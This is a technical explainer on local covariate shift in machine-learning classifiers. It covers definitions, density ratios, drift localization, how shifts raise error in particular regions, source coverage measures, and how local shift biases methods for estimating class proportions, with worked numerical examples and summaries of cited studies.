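# Local covariate shift: when the inputs to a classifier change in only part of the input space

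## What is local covariate shift, and how does it differ from global shift?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email, or benign or malignant for a photograph of a skin lesion. Its developers fit it to examples with known classes, called labels, and estimate its accuracy on further examples from the same collection. That estimate is reliable only to the extent that later inputs resemble the collected ones. Often they do not, because a clinic begins to see different patients or a shop takes on a new line of goods. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same (in statistics, a covariate is an input variable). The shift is local when it affects only part of the range of possible inputs, and global when it affects all of it. This distinction is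 less clean than it sounds, because probabilities sum to 1, so a rise in one part of the range forces a fall elsewhere.

Some notation first. An input is x and its label is y. The source distribution, P, describes the data on which the developers trained and tested the classifier. The target distribution, Q, describes the data that the classifier meets in use. A region S is any subset of the input space, whether a rule, a cluster or a neighbourhood picks it out, and its share is the fraction of all inputs that fall in it. The joint probability of an input and a label factors in two ways,

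P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y),

and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

- Covariate shift: Q(x) ≠ P(x), but Q(y | x) = P(y | x). A spam filter starts to receive many more newsletters, and a newsletter with a given wording is as likely to be spam as before.
- Prior probability shift: Q(y) ≠ P(y), but Q(x | y) = P(x | y). A program that learned to read the ten decimal digits now reads binary numerals, so that only 0s and 1s turn up, in the same handwriting as before.
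- Concept shift: Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). A medical body lowers the threshold for high blood pressure, and a reading that used to count as normal no longer does.

Researchers who work on data streams, where inputs arrive one after another, use different terms for these changes. They call a change in P(x) virtual drift or data drift, and a change in P(y | x) real drift (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*). Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer use "concept drift" for any change of distribution, so a reader can't tell from the term alone whether P(y | x) changed.

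### Two measures of change

The density ratio compares the two distributions point by point:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

A value of 3 means that an input is three times as likely in use as it was in the source data, and a value of 1 means no change. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) studies people who change their own features in response to a classifier, and it uses this ratio to measure the amount of adaptation at each point. The average of w over the source distribution is always 1, so if some inputs become more likely, others must become less likely. If users send a kind of input that never occurred in the source data, P(x) is zero for those inputs, so w has no finite value and reweighting the source data cannot make up for the missing cases.

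The total variation distance summarizes the whole change in one number, the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) over all sets A. It runs from 0 to 1. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares road tests of self-driving cars made in different traffic, relates this distance to how accurately a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best possible classifier has accuracy a on a mix of equal numbers of each, the total variation distance is 2(a − ½). The distance is therefore 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing, at 50% accuracy, and 1 when its accuracy is perfect.

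### A damaged sensor and a bloom of plankton

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) divides covariate shift into global and local. The paper is about quantification, the task of estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled data.

In their global shift, the way things in the world become inputs changes for all of them. For example, a sensor is partly damaged, or a camera is used under new lighting. Another of their examples is Twitter's decision in 2017 to raise the length limit from 140 to 280 characters, which made both positive and negative tweets longer. They call global shift pure if the class proportions stay the same, and mixed if these change too.

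In the local shift that González and colleagues describe, the instrument works as well as before, but a subclass that the labels do not show becomes more or less common. For example, ecologists photograph water samples to estimate how much plankton of each kind they contain. Because there are so many species, the ecologists group them into broad classes. When one species multiplies, its class grows and the pictures in that class come to look more like that species, while pictures in the other classes look the same as before. González and colleagues point out that if the labels named the species, the same event would be ordinary prior probability shift.

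In the sensor example, damage leaves P(y | x) unchanged only in special cases, such as when the affected feature has no bearing on the label. Suppose that a device measures some quantity, that any part with a true value above 100 is defective, and that damage adds 5 to every reading. A reading of 103 used to mean a defective part but now means a sound one, so P(y | x) has changed, which is concept shift by the definitions above.

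The experiment on product reviews by González and colleagues also departs from their definition. The condition they label global changes the ratio of book reviews to electronics reviews, which alters the shares of two regions but not the way a review becomes an input. Their local condition changes the number of positive reviews in only one category. In practice, then, they distinguish a change that affects both classes from a change that affects only one, which they call "asymmetric".

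Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, distinguish local from global drift differently. They consider changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the inputs, the labels, or both may shift. They start from the usual split between drift that affects the entire stream and drift that affects particular clusters or classes, but find it too shallow and also count the classes affected. In their scheme, a class drifts locally when its old distribution persists and a new piece joins it, and globally when a new distribution replaces the old one.

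An earlier use of the term is geographical. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (2017), a study of electricity theft and similar losses, groups customers by location at four levels, from region down to neighbourhood, and maps the "local covariate shifts" at each level. The map looks smooth at the regional level, but municipalities and localities with very strong shifts stand out at finer levels. How local a shift appears therefore depends on how finely one divides the input space. *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021) also allows for several localised shifts at once, each in a different part of the space.

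A change in a few regions of the input space also differs from a change in a few features. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network, FSL-Net, to look for the changed features, meaning the smallest set of columns in a data table whose removal makes the source and target distributions equal.

### Two forms of local shift

The phrase "only region S has changed" can mean two different things, and they lead to different density ratios.

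In the first form, P and Q agree on every set outside S:

P(A) = Q(A) for every set A that lies outside S.

Lu and colleagues use this condition in a theorem, where they state it for regions of a compact numerical space into which a neural network has mapped their traffic scenarios. The condition implies that w = 1 outside S. Since the probability outside S doesn't change, the total probability of S doesn't either, and probability mass moves only within S.

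Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have a rare disease, half of them under 60 and half over. Later, those under 60 with the disease make up 1.8% of all patients, and those over 60 with it make up 0.2%. The density ratio is 1.8 for the younger patients with the disease, 0.2 for the older ones and 1 for everybody else. The total variation distance is 0.8 percentage points. When a shift only moves mass within S, here the patients with the disease, this distance can't exceed the share of S, because that is all the mass there is to move.

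In the second form the share of S changes, from p to q. Within S the relative frequencies of inputs stay as they were, and so do those outside it. Then

w(x) = q / p for x inside S,

w(x) = (1 − q) / (1 − p) for x outside S.

Suppose patients with the rare disease go from 2% to 6% of the total. The ratio is then 0.06 / 0.02 = 3 inside S and 0.94 / 0.98, or about 0.96, outside it. Its average over the source distribution is 1, as it should be (0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 1). P and Q differ most on S, so the total variation distance is 4 percentage points, and the best classifier could tell source patients from target patients with an accuracy of only 52%.

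A plankton bloom is close to the second form, and so is the most natural road-test example, in which one type of cut-in (another car pulling into the lane ahead) becomes more frequent. The theorem of Lu and colleagues applies exactly to such a case only if S also includes the inputs that became rarer as a result.

The two forms can occur together, in which case w(x) inside S is q/p times the ratio for the movement within S. Hinder and colleagues give a more general version of this decomposition in their survey. They divide the input space into cells and separate the movement of probability between cells from the change within a cell.

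### When does a point count as changed?

A precise definition of the changed region exists. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, attach to each input X the time T at which it arrived, and define the drifting set as

L = {x : Pr(T | X = x) ≠ Pr(T)}.

Suppose we pool the inputs from before and after the change and draw one at random. A point x has not drifted if knowing that the input is x doesn't change the probability that it came from after the change. When the two periods have equal numbers of inputs, that probability at x is w(x) / (1 + w(x)), which equals ½, the probability without knowing x, only when w(x) = 1. With unequal numbers the formula changes, but the drifting set is still the set of points where w differs from 1.

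This is what we want for the first form of local shift, because L then lies inside S. For the second form, the definition has the awkward result that every point drifts. In the clinic example, the probability that a patient comes from the later period is 0.75 for those with the rare disease and 0.49 for the rest, compared with 0.50 overall. The patients without the disease therefore count as drifting too, because 0.49 differs slightly from 0.50.

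Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) use the same condition as Lu and colleagues in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, where they look for the smallest set outside which the distributions before and after drift coincide. They add that this set is unique, and that it is non-empty exactly when there is drift. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues state that the region must also keep a constant share of the probability mass over time. They show why with a distribution in three segments. Nothing changes within any segment, but mass moves from the upper half to the lower left, then to the lower right and back again, so every point in the space is affected.

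This may seem perverse to a clinician. If the clinic saw 980 other patients a month before and still sees 980 now, while the number with the rare disease rose from 20 to about 63, the group of 980 hasn't changed. Its share fell only because the total grew. To match this intuition, one could require only that w be constant outside S, whatever the constant. The second form meets that condition, but w is also constant inside S, so the condition still holds if the two groups are swapped and the 98% is treated as having shrunk while the 2% stayed the same. The condition therefore doesn't identify the small group as the one that changed.

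Smooth shifts can change the density almost everywhere. A normal (Gaussian) distribution spreads over the entire space, as Hinder and colleagues note in the survey, so even a slight move changes the density at almost every point. González and colleagues define local shift using an example whose hidden subclasses are also Gaussian. Simulated shifts have the same property. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on a prediction model for tabular data, creates covariate shift by picking a random centre μ and giving each row a weight proportional to exp(−τ‖x − μ‖), where τ sets the strength. The shifted data concentrate around μ, but the density ratio w equals 1 only at one distance from μ, so the density changes almost everywhere.

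"Local" therefore needs a tolerance, so that a point counts as changed only if w is far enough from 1. Methods for finding the region include some form of tolerance. To locate drift, *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* trains a model to predict "before" or "after" from x and marks a point as drifting when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and the overall rate exceeds a set threshold. In the clinic example, with exact probabilities, that divergence is about 0.13 inside S and 0.0002 outside, so any threshold between those values gives the answer the clinician expects.

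Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, makes the tolerance explicit for inputs that fall into r categories. A small change across all categories and a large change in two of them can produce the same overall test statistic, so Ba splits the statistic into contributions by category. A category counts as part of the drift if it contributes more than a chosen fraction of the total. The default is 2/r, twice what each category would contribute if the drift were even. Ba says this threshold is for reporting, not testing. If one of fifty equally common categories grew from 2% to 6% while the others shrank in proportion, the growing category would contribute about 96% of the statistic and each of the others less than 0.1%, compared with a default threshold of 4%.

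The tolerance works in these cases because S is small. If a region grows from 20% to 60% of all inputs, the density ratio inside it is still 3, but the ratio outside it is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so inputs outside the region become half as frequent. That shift would not count as local under any sensible tolerance. Whether a shift is local therefore depends on the change in the region's share, q − p, as well as the factor q/p by which it grew.

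### Hidden subclasses and overlapping classes

Covariate shift also requires P(y | x) to stay fixed. A shift that selects inputs by x alone meets this requirement automatically. *TAFFY* explains that its simulated shift leaves the label probabilities unchanged because the weights depend only on the features. Making a hidden subclass more common does not automatically meet the requirement, because the subclass belongs to one class and the shift therefore selects by label as well as by input.

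González and colleagues describe each class as a mixture of two components, and their local shift makes one of the positive components more common. Consider a single point x. Let a be the weight of the positive components there (how common each is, times its density at x) and b the weight of the negative ones. The probability of a positive label is

P(y = 1 | x) = a / (a + b).

If the two weights are equal, this probability is ½. Suppose that a comes entirely from the growing component, and that this component doubles relative to everything else. The probability becomes 2a / (2a + b), which is ⅔. By the definitions above, this change is concept shift at x, even though the classes are defined as before and the members of the subclass look the same.

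Where only positives occur, b is zero and the probability stays at 1. Doubling the component doubles the odds, but this barely changes the probability where one class already dominates. For example, 0.99 rises to about 0.995. The label probabilities therefore stay exactly fixed only where the classes do not overlap, and they change most where the classes mix, which is also where classification is hardest. González and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change in class proportions can compromise the condition, but say that under mild conditions one may assume that P(y | x) does not change, or not significantly. The arithmetic indicates that these mild conditions must ensure that the growing subclass overlaps little with the other class.

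The same calculation applies when an entire class grows, so prior probability shift also changes P(y | x) wherever classes overlap. If the classes do not overlap, the same change can fit the definitions of both prior probability shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues give the example of positives and negatives spread uniformly over two separate intervals. Increasing the share of positives changes P(y) but not P(x | y), and it also changes P(x) but not P(y | x). They remove the ambiguity by requiring that P(x | y) also change under covariate shift.

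If the positive weight a and the negative weight b at x both double, the probability of a positive label is 2a / (2a + 2b), which is still a / (a + b). In the second form of local shift, a whole region becomes more common but keeps the same proportions of positives and negatives, so this form is covariate shift in the strict sense however much the classes overlap.

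## How can a classifier get worse in one region when the correct labels have not changed?

A classifier gets worse in a region when inputs that it already got wrong become more common there. If neither the classifier nor P(y | x) changes, the probability of a wrong answer on any given x stays the same, so the region's error rate rises only because the frequencies of its inputs have changed.

To make this exact, let r(x) be the error at a point, meaning the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. The overall error is the average of r(x) over all inputs, so it is ∫ r(x) P(x) dx for the source distribution and ∫ r(x) Q(x) dx for the target distribution. Subtracting one from the other gives

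change in error = ∫ r(x) (Q(x) − P(x)) dx.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) defines the expected loss at x separately for source and target, because P(y | x) may differ between them. Under covariate shift, the two losses are equal wherever both distributions have inputs, and the paper's formula reduces to the one above.

Because Q(x) − P(x) sums to zero, covariate shift of any size leaves the error rate unchanged if the classifier errs equally often everywhere. The error rate rises only if probability moves, on balance, to inputs where r(x) is higher, and it falls if probability moves, on balance, to inputs where r(x) is lower.

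The two forms of local shift affect the region differently. When a region S grows from share p to share q and keeps its internal proportions, the formula becomes

change in error = (q − p) × (error inside S − error outside S).

Suppose the clinic's classifier is wrong on 30% of patients with the rare disease and 5% of the others. If patients with the disease grow from 2% to 6% of all patients, overall error rises from 5.5% to 6.5%, but the error rate within each group does not change. The error rate within S can change when the distribution of inputs shifts inside S. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 50% of the younger patients with the disease and 10% of the older ones. If the younger patients go from half of the group to nine-tenths, the group's error rate rises from 30% to 46%. Overall error rises by only 0.32 percentage points, because the group is 2% of patients.

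Inputs that are rare or absent in the source data need separate treatment, because we cannot estimate r(x) for them from source examples. Cai and colleagues handle this with a third distribution, whose density is proportional to P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)) and is therefore high only where both source and target have many inputs. They split a change in performance into three steps. The first, from the source to this shared distribution, measures the effect of familiar but difficult inputs becoming more common. The second replaces the source labels with the target labels on the shared distribution; it measures concept shift and is zero under covariate shift. The third, from the shared distribution to the target, measures the effect of poor results on new inputs. They concede that the division between the first and third steps is somewhat arbitrary. Their example is a model that predicts employment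 and is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. The two states can differ both in who lives there and in how likely a given person is to have a job, so we cannot tell from the nine-point drop alone which difference matters.

### Why some regions have more errors

Suppose the input is a single number. The correct label is positive above 0 and below −3, and negative in between. A developer fits a single threshold at 0, so the classifier labels inputs above 0 positive and all others negative. It is wrong on every input below −3 and right on the rest. If 1% of source inputs lie below −3, its error is 1%, which rises to 5% if that share grows to 5%.

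The error occurs because the model family allows only one threshold. Retraining on the new data would put that threshold back at 0, as long as each of the other two stretches holds more than 5% of the inputs. A model with two thresholds would eliminate the error.

Suppose instead that inputs below −3 are equally likely to be positive or negative. Every classifier is then wrong on half of them on average, so the region adds 0.5 percentage points to the error when it contains 1% of the inputs and 2.5 points when it contains 5%. Retraining cannot prevent this increase. Only a further measurement that separates the positives from the negatives in that region could lower the error.

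Sparse training data can have the same effect as a poor model family. Suppose the labels are as in the first version and the model is flexible enough to represent both boundaries, but only one source input in 10,000 lies below −3. A training set of 10,000 examples then has a 37% chance of containing none from that region. A model trained without any will probably extend the negative label from the neighbouring stretch. This produces an error of 0.01%, which is too small for an ordinary test to reveal. If the region grows to 5% of inputs, the error rises to 5%. A few hundred labelled examples from below −3 would fix this.

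Statisticians divide a classifier's error into noise, bias and variance. *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2012) expresses the overall error as the integral of P(x) times the sum of noise, squared bias and variance at x. In that formula, a covariate shift changes only the weights P(x). Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use a version for right-or-wrong predictions to explain why a classifier errs more on one group of people than on another. Noise is the error of the best possible classifier at x. Bias is whether the majority vote of models trained on many hypothetical training sets differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is how often a single model disagrees with that vote. In a two-class problem, variance lowers the error where the vote is wrong, because any model that disagrees with the vote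 is then right.

Chen and colleagues propose collecting more variables to reduce noise, using a more flexible model to reduce bias, and adding examples from the group to reduce variance. When error differs between groups, a change in the groups' shares can raise the overall error, though Chen and colleagues were not studying shift. In one of their tests, on mortality in critical care, accuracy for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups.

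A learning curve can help distinguish error caused by too little training data from error caused by noise or bias. Chen and colleagues fit each group's error to a curve of the form a·n^(−b) + c, where n is the number of training examples from the group. If the curve is 2n^(−0.5) + 0.10, for example, the error is 30% with 100 examples, 20% with 400 and 12% with 10,000. The constant 10% is noise plus bias. Chen and colleagues caution that c is often hard to estimate from the available sample sizes, and that noise is hard to separate from bias when inputs have many dimensions.

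The cause of a shift also determines whether changing the model would protect against it. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, note that a shift towards fewer ambiguous examples affects most models similarly. By contrast, moving handwritten characters sideways typically lowers the accuracy of fully connected neural networks but hardly affects convolutional ones, which apply the same filters at every position in an image.

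### How well do the source data cover the target?

Thin data is the cause that theory can say most about. The natural quantity to look at is the amount of source probability near each target input. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, define

ρ_h(P, Q) = ∫ 1 / P(B(x, h)) dQ(x),

where B(x, h) is the ball of radius h around x. For each target input, one takes the source probability within distance h, inverts it, and averages the results over the target distribution. Despite the paper's title, a larger value means a worse match.

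Their results concern regression, where the task is to predict a number. They analyse a simple method that predicts the value at x by averaging the labels of all training examples within distance h. Let the true function change by at most L·d^s over a distance d, with s between 0 and 1. With n source examples, the expected squared error at x is at most

L²h^(2s) + K / (n·P(B(x, h))),

where K depends on the noise and on the size of the function. The first term is the cost of averaging over neighbours whose true values differ from the one at x. The second is the cost of having few neighbours, since n·P(B(x, h)) is the expected number of them. Averaging the second term over the target inputs gives K·ρ_h / n.

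A small region can dominate this measure. Suppose that 99% of target inputs have a tenth of the source probability within distance h, and the other 1% have only one ten-thousandth. Then ρ_h is 0.99/0.1 + 0.01/0.0001, or about 110, and the small region accounts for 100 of it. If the region grows to 5% of target inputs, ρ_h rises to about 510, and the region accounts for 98% of it. With 10,000 source examples, an input in the small region has about one neighbour within distance h, while an input elsewhere has about 1,000. The measure overstates the damage to a classifier, though, because overall error cannot rise by more than the probability that has moved.

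The faster ρ_h grows as h shrinks, the more slowly the error can fall. For inputs between 0 and 1, Pathak and colleagues show that if ρ_h grows no faster than h^(−τ), with τ at least 1, the squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+τ)), and that no method has a better worst-case rate. When s = 1 and the inputs are uniform with no shift, τ is 1 and the rate is n^(−2/3), so halving the error takes 2.8 times as many examples. If τ is 4 instead, the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the error takes eight times as many.

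Because ρ_h is an average, it gives a less pessimistic error bound than a measure based on the worst point. In one example from Pathak and colleagues, the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the source density is proportional to a power of x. If the power is 2, a tenth of the target inputs lie below 0.1, but only one source input in a thousand does. For s = 1, the transfer exponent, an earlier measure by Kpotufe and Martinet that requires a minimum level of source coverage around every target input, gives a rate of n^(−2/5), while ρ_h gives the faster rate of n^(−1/2).

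The average still breaks down if some target inputs have no source data near them, because 1 / P(B(x, h)) is then infinite. Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift*, get round this for two-class problems. Their measure lets nearby points stand in for x:

Δ_V(P, Q; h) = ∫ min over x′ in V(x) of 1 / P(B(x′, h)) dQ(x).

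Suppose η(x) is the probability of a positive label at x. The vicinity V(x) contains x itself and every x′ for which 2C·d(x, x′)^s is less than |η(x) − ½|, where d is distance and C and s describe how smoothly η varies. Within that distance η cannot cross ½, so the best prediction at x′ is also the best prediction at x. The more certain the label at x, the wider its vicinity, so vicinities are narrow near the decision boundary.

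If Δ_V grows no faster than h^(−τ), the excess error, meaning the error above that of the best possible classifier, falls at least as fast as

n^(−(1+m) / (2+m+max(1, τ/s))),

apart from a logarithmic factor when τ = s. The number m is larger when fewer target inputs have labels close to a coin flip. In their example the source is uniform between −7/8 and 7/8, the target is uniform between −1 and 1, and η rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. An eighth of the target inputs lie outside the range of the source, so ρ_h is infinite for small h. At x = 1, however, the vicinity reaches back to 0.5, where source examples are plentiful, and the excess error falls as n^(−1/2) apart from the logarithm. Fujikawa and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on synthetic data with ten target examples and between 256 and 262,144 source examples. The excess error kept falling when they set the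 number of neighbours by their own theory, and did not fall when they set it by the earlier one.

A gap in the source data does little harm when the labels on both sides of it agree with the labels inside. In the threshold example, the nearest neighbours of the region below −3 have the opposite label, so the classifier needs source examples from that region.

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the theory to unbounded inputs and to inputs near a lower-dimensional surface. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, points out that both the transfer exponent and the growth rate of ρ_h become infinite when inputs are unbounded. The paper replaces them with the largest γ for which the average of P(x)^(−γ) over target inputs stays finite, where P(x) is the source density. With n source examples and d-dimensional inputs, the squared error at x is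 roughly (n·P(x))^(−2s/(2s+d)). In one dimension with s = 1, a source density 100 times lower therefore makes the squared error about 22 times as large. *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that even arbitrary smoothness of the function does not make up for poor coverage when estimating an average over the target distribution. For target data close to a smooth surface of lower dimension, *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) finds that the earlier transfer exponents can fail to give the best rates.

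### A region-by-region test

In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) measured errors separately where inputs had become rarer and where they had become more common. They drew 20,000 training examples from a standard normal distribution, then moved, stretched or rotated that distribution to make the target data. A fixed rule, in either a simple or a more complex version, assigned the labels. They ran twelve experiments with two input variables and six with four. They tested a support vector machine, logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), Gaussian naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, all with a standard software library's default settings. They split the input space where the density ratio w equals 1 and tested each classifier on 10,000 points from each side.

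With two variables, the random forest lost between 0.1% and 2.1% of its accuracy. In the hardest of these experiments the other four classifiers lost 26% to 36%. With four variables the forest lost its advantage, and the complexity of the labelling rule mattered most.

The abstract reports losses above 25% in most of the higher-dimensional cases, but the detailed results support this only for one metric under one labelling rule. Accuracy fell by more than 25% in only 3 of the 30 four-variable results. Under the complex labelling rule, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, fell by more than 25% in 14 of 15 results. Some of those falls mean little, because logistic regression and naive Bayes had coefficients below 0.01 before any shift.

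The results by region are more informative. The table gives accuracy under the complex rule with four variables, first where w is at most 1 and then where w is above 1.

| Change to the inputs | Random forest | k-nearest neighbours | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 92% / 77% | 90% / 76% | 77% / 59% |
| Stretched | 93% / 70% | 92% / 69% | 76% / 51% |
| Moved, stretched and rotated | 92% / 60% | 91% / 62% | 73% / 50% |

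All three classifiers do well where source data were dense and much worse where the target has more inputs than the source. In the same experiments, logistic regression and naive Bayes were right about half the time in both regions. Their r(x) was equally bad everywhere, so moving the inputs could not lower their accuracy much. Their loss of at most 1.2% is therefore not evidence of robustness.

This study's tests cover bias and variance but not noise, because random forests reached nearly 100% accuracy with two variables, which would be impossible if labels near the boundary were random. The study also uses only synthetic data. Bayram and Ahmed also use "local" for a change along one axis, such as moving the entire distribution by three standard deviations. The total variation distance for that move is about 0.87, so it is far from local in the sense used here.

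More recent experiments on real data use shifts that are closer to a change in one region. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses tables of census, credit and health data and excludes the rows in one category of each categorical feature in turn. It uses XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees. Its experiments are meant to compare ways of weighting source data and of finding the features behind a change in performance, so they do not repeat the region-by-region comparison.

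### What produces a local shift

Often the classifier is used on a different population from the one it was trained on. Pathak and colleagues mention medical trials, which may recruit from only one subgroup of the people whom doctors later treat. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) describes a similar case from Japan, in which researchers trained classifiers on records from private employment agencies and wanted results that would hold for the population in a government survey. They weighted the agency records by an estimated density ratio to match the survey population. The mismatch is well documented, but whether it is local depends on who is missing from the agency records. If the agencies rarely see certain occupations or age groups but their clients are otherwise typical, those groups are the badly covered region.

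A local shift can also start at one site. If one hospital in a network opens a stroke unit, stroke patients become more common in the pooled data, with no noticeable change at the other hospitals. New equipment at that hospital, like the damaged sensor, can also alter P(y | x). Shifts caused by seasonal demand are easier to predict. A shop receives many reviews of garden furniture in spring and few in winter, so a classifier that often misclassifies them makes more errors every spring and appears to recover every autumn.

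Attackers produce local shift on purpose. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) lists spam filtering among the applications of covariate shift. A spammer has good reason to look for messages that the filter lets through and then send more of them, and the same is true of people who commit fraud or spread malware. In the other cases, it is partly luck whether the classifier is weak in the growing region, but attackers make inputs more common because their r(x) is high.

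Like the growth of a hidden subclass, such an attack changes P(y | x) if the region also contains legitimate inputs that do not increase in proportion. Suppose a fraud detector accepts every transaction of a certain kind, and 1 in 100 of them is fraudulent, so r(x) is 1%. If criminals then make 20 times as many of these transactions while honest customers make the same number, 20 in 119 are fraudulent and r(x) is 17%. An investigator could still label each transaction as easily as before, but the detector now performs worse on the same inputs.

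## What does local shift do to estimates of how common each class is?

Some users of a classifier only need to know the proportion of inputs in each class. Estimating these proportions is called quantification. For example, a campaign team wants to know what share of this week's tweets about a politician is positive, and an ecologist wants to know how much of a water sample belongs to each class of plankton. The usual corrections for a change in class proportions rely on an assumption that local shift can violate.

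A poor classifier can still estimate class proportions well, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, point out that classification aims for a small sum of false positives and false negatives, while quantification aims for a small difference between them. A classifier that labels 50 negative tweets as positive and 50 positive tweets as negative still counts the right number of each.

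### Six ways to estimate a proportion

González and colleagues compared six methods, all of which start from a classifier. The simplest, classify and count (CC), labels every input and reports the fraction that came out positive. Let θ be the true fraction of positives in the target data, tpr the fraction of positives that the classifier detects, and fpr the fraction of negatives that it mistakes for positives. Then

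count = tpr × θ + fpr × (1 − θ).

If tpr is 80%, fpr is 10% and θ is 10%, the count is 17%. Adjusted classify and count (ACC) takes tpr and fpr from labelled source data and solves for θ:

adjusted count = (count − fpr) / (tpr − fpr).

Here that gives 0.07 / 0.7, or 10%.

Probabilistic classify and count (PCC) averages s(x), the classifier's estimate of the probability that x is positive, so an input the classifier is unsure about counts as about half a positive instead of zero or one. Its adjusted version, PACC, applies the same formula to this average, but replaces tpr with the average score of source positives and fpr with the average score of source negatives.

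DyS is a distribution-matching method. It makes one histogram of scores for the source positives and another for the source negatives, then looks for the mixture of the two that best fits the histogram of target scores. The weight of the positive histogram is the estimated proportion of positives in the target data.

SLD takes its name from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, and it uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps until the result settles. Let π be the fraction of positives in the source data and θ the current guess for the target. SLD first updates the odds for every target input:

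new odds = s(x) / (1 − s(x)) × [θ / (1 − θ)] / [π / (1 − π)].

It then turns the odds back into probabilities and uses their average as the next θ. If half the source data are positive and the current θ is 25%, a score of 0.6 falls to 0.33.

ACC, PACC, DyS and SLD all assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. When this holds and only the class proportions change, the change is called prior probability shift. The two rates and the two histograms then carry over from source to target, so the corrections work well. When González and colleagues changed the fraction of positive product reviews by 50 percentage points, picking reviews at random within each class, the average error was about 17 points for CC and 16 for PCC. It was about 9 for ACC, 4 for PACC, and 3 or less for DyS and SLD.

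### How the correction fails

Suppose half of the source reviews are positive, and two-thirds of the positive ones are about books and the rest about electronics. The classifier detects 90% of positive book reviews but only 60% of positive electronics reviews, and it misclassifies 10% of negative reviews as positive in each category. The estimated true positive rate (tpr) is therefore 80%.

Now the positive book reviews disappear, leaving 25% of the target reviews positive, all of them about electronics. The plain count is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 22.5%. The adjusted count is (0.225 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 17.9%, which is further from the true 25% because the formula is based on the classifier missing one positive in five, and it now misses two in five.

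The size of the error follows from the two equations above. If t is the detection rate that actually holds in the target data, then

adjusted count = θ × (t − fpr) / (tpr − fpr).

Each positive electronics review therefore counts as 0.71 (0.5 / 0.7) of a review, and each positive book review counts as 1.14 reviews. These weights average to 1 in the source data, so the correction is exact only if the ratio of positive electronics reviews to positive book reviews stays the same as in the source data. The table shows the results for several changes from the same source data.

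| Change in the positive reviews | True proportion | Plain count | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds become rarer | 25% | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Only book reviews become rarer | 25% | 22.5% | 17.9% |
| Both kinds become more common | 75% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Only book reviews become more common | 75% | 67.5% | 82.1% |
| Only electronics reviews become more common | 75% | 52.5% | 60.7% |

Plain counting is clearly more accurate than the adjusted count in only one of these cases. The two are about equally wrong in the fourth row, and the adjusted count is better in the last row, though still 14 points too low.

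The correction helps more when the class is rare. Suppose that a class of plankton makes up 5% of a sample. Four-fifths of it belongs to species that the classifier detects 90% of the time, and one-fifth to a species that it detects 60% of the time. The false positive rate is again 10%. The harder species then triples from 1% to 3% of the sample, which brings the class to 7%. The adjusted count rises from 5% to about 6.4%, only two-thirds of the true increase. The plain count rises from 13.7% to 14.7%, half of the true increase, and is about twice the true figure because most of it is false positives.

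### The experiment with product reviews

González and colleagues tested local shift on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. They kept reviews of at least 200 characters that at least one user had marked as useful. They dropped three-star reviews, and treated those with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative. All six methods used logistic regression on the words of the review. The training set had 2,500 reviews from each category, and half of the 5,000 were positive. Book reviews made up two-thirds of the positives and one-third of the negatives.

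They varied only the number of positive book reviews in the target samples. Adding these reviews raised the proportion of positives from 25% to 75% in steps of 5 points, and the sample size from about 333 reviews to 1,000. They drew 50 samples at each of the 11 proportions and repeated everything 10 times with new training sets, which makes 5,500 samples for each method. The paper gives 60,500, but that is the total for its experiment on prior probability shift, which also varied the proportion of positives in the training set.

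González and colleagues also ran the same target proportions with both categories changing together. Compared with that baseline, the four adjusting methods did worse under local shift, while CC and PCC did better, most visibly at the extremes. They show the errors in box plots and give no averages, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

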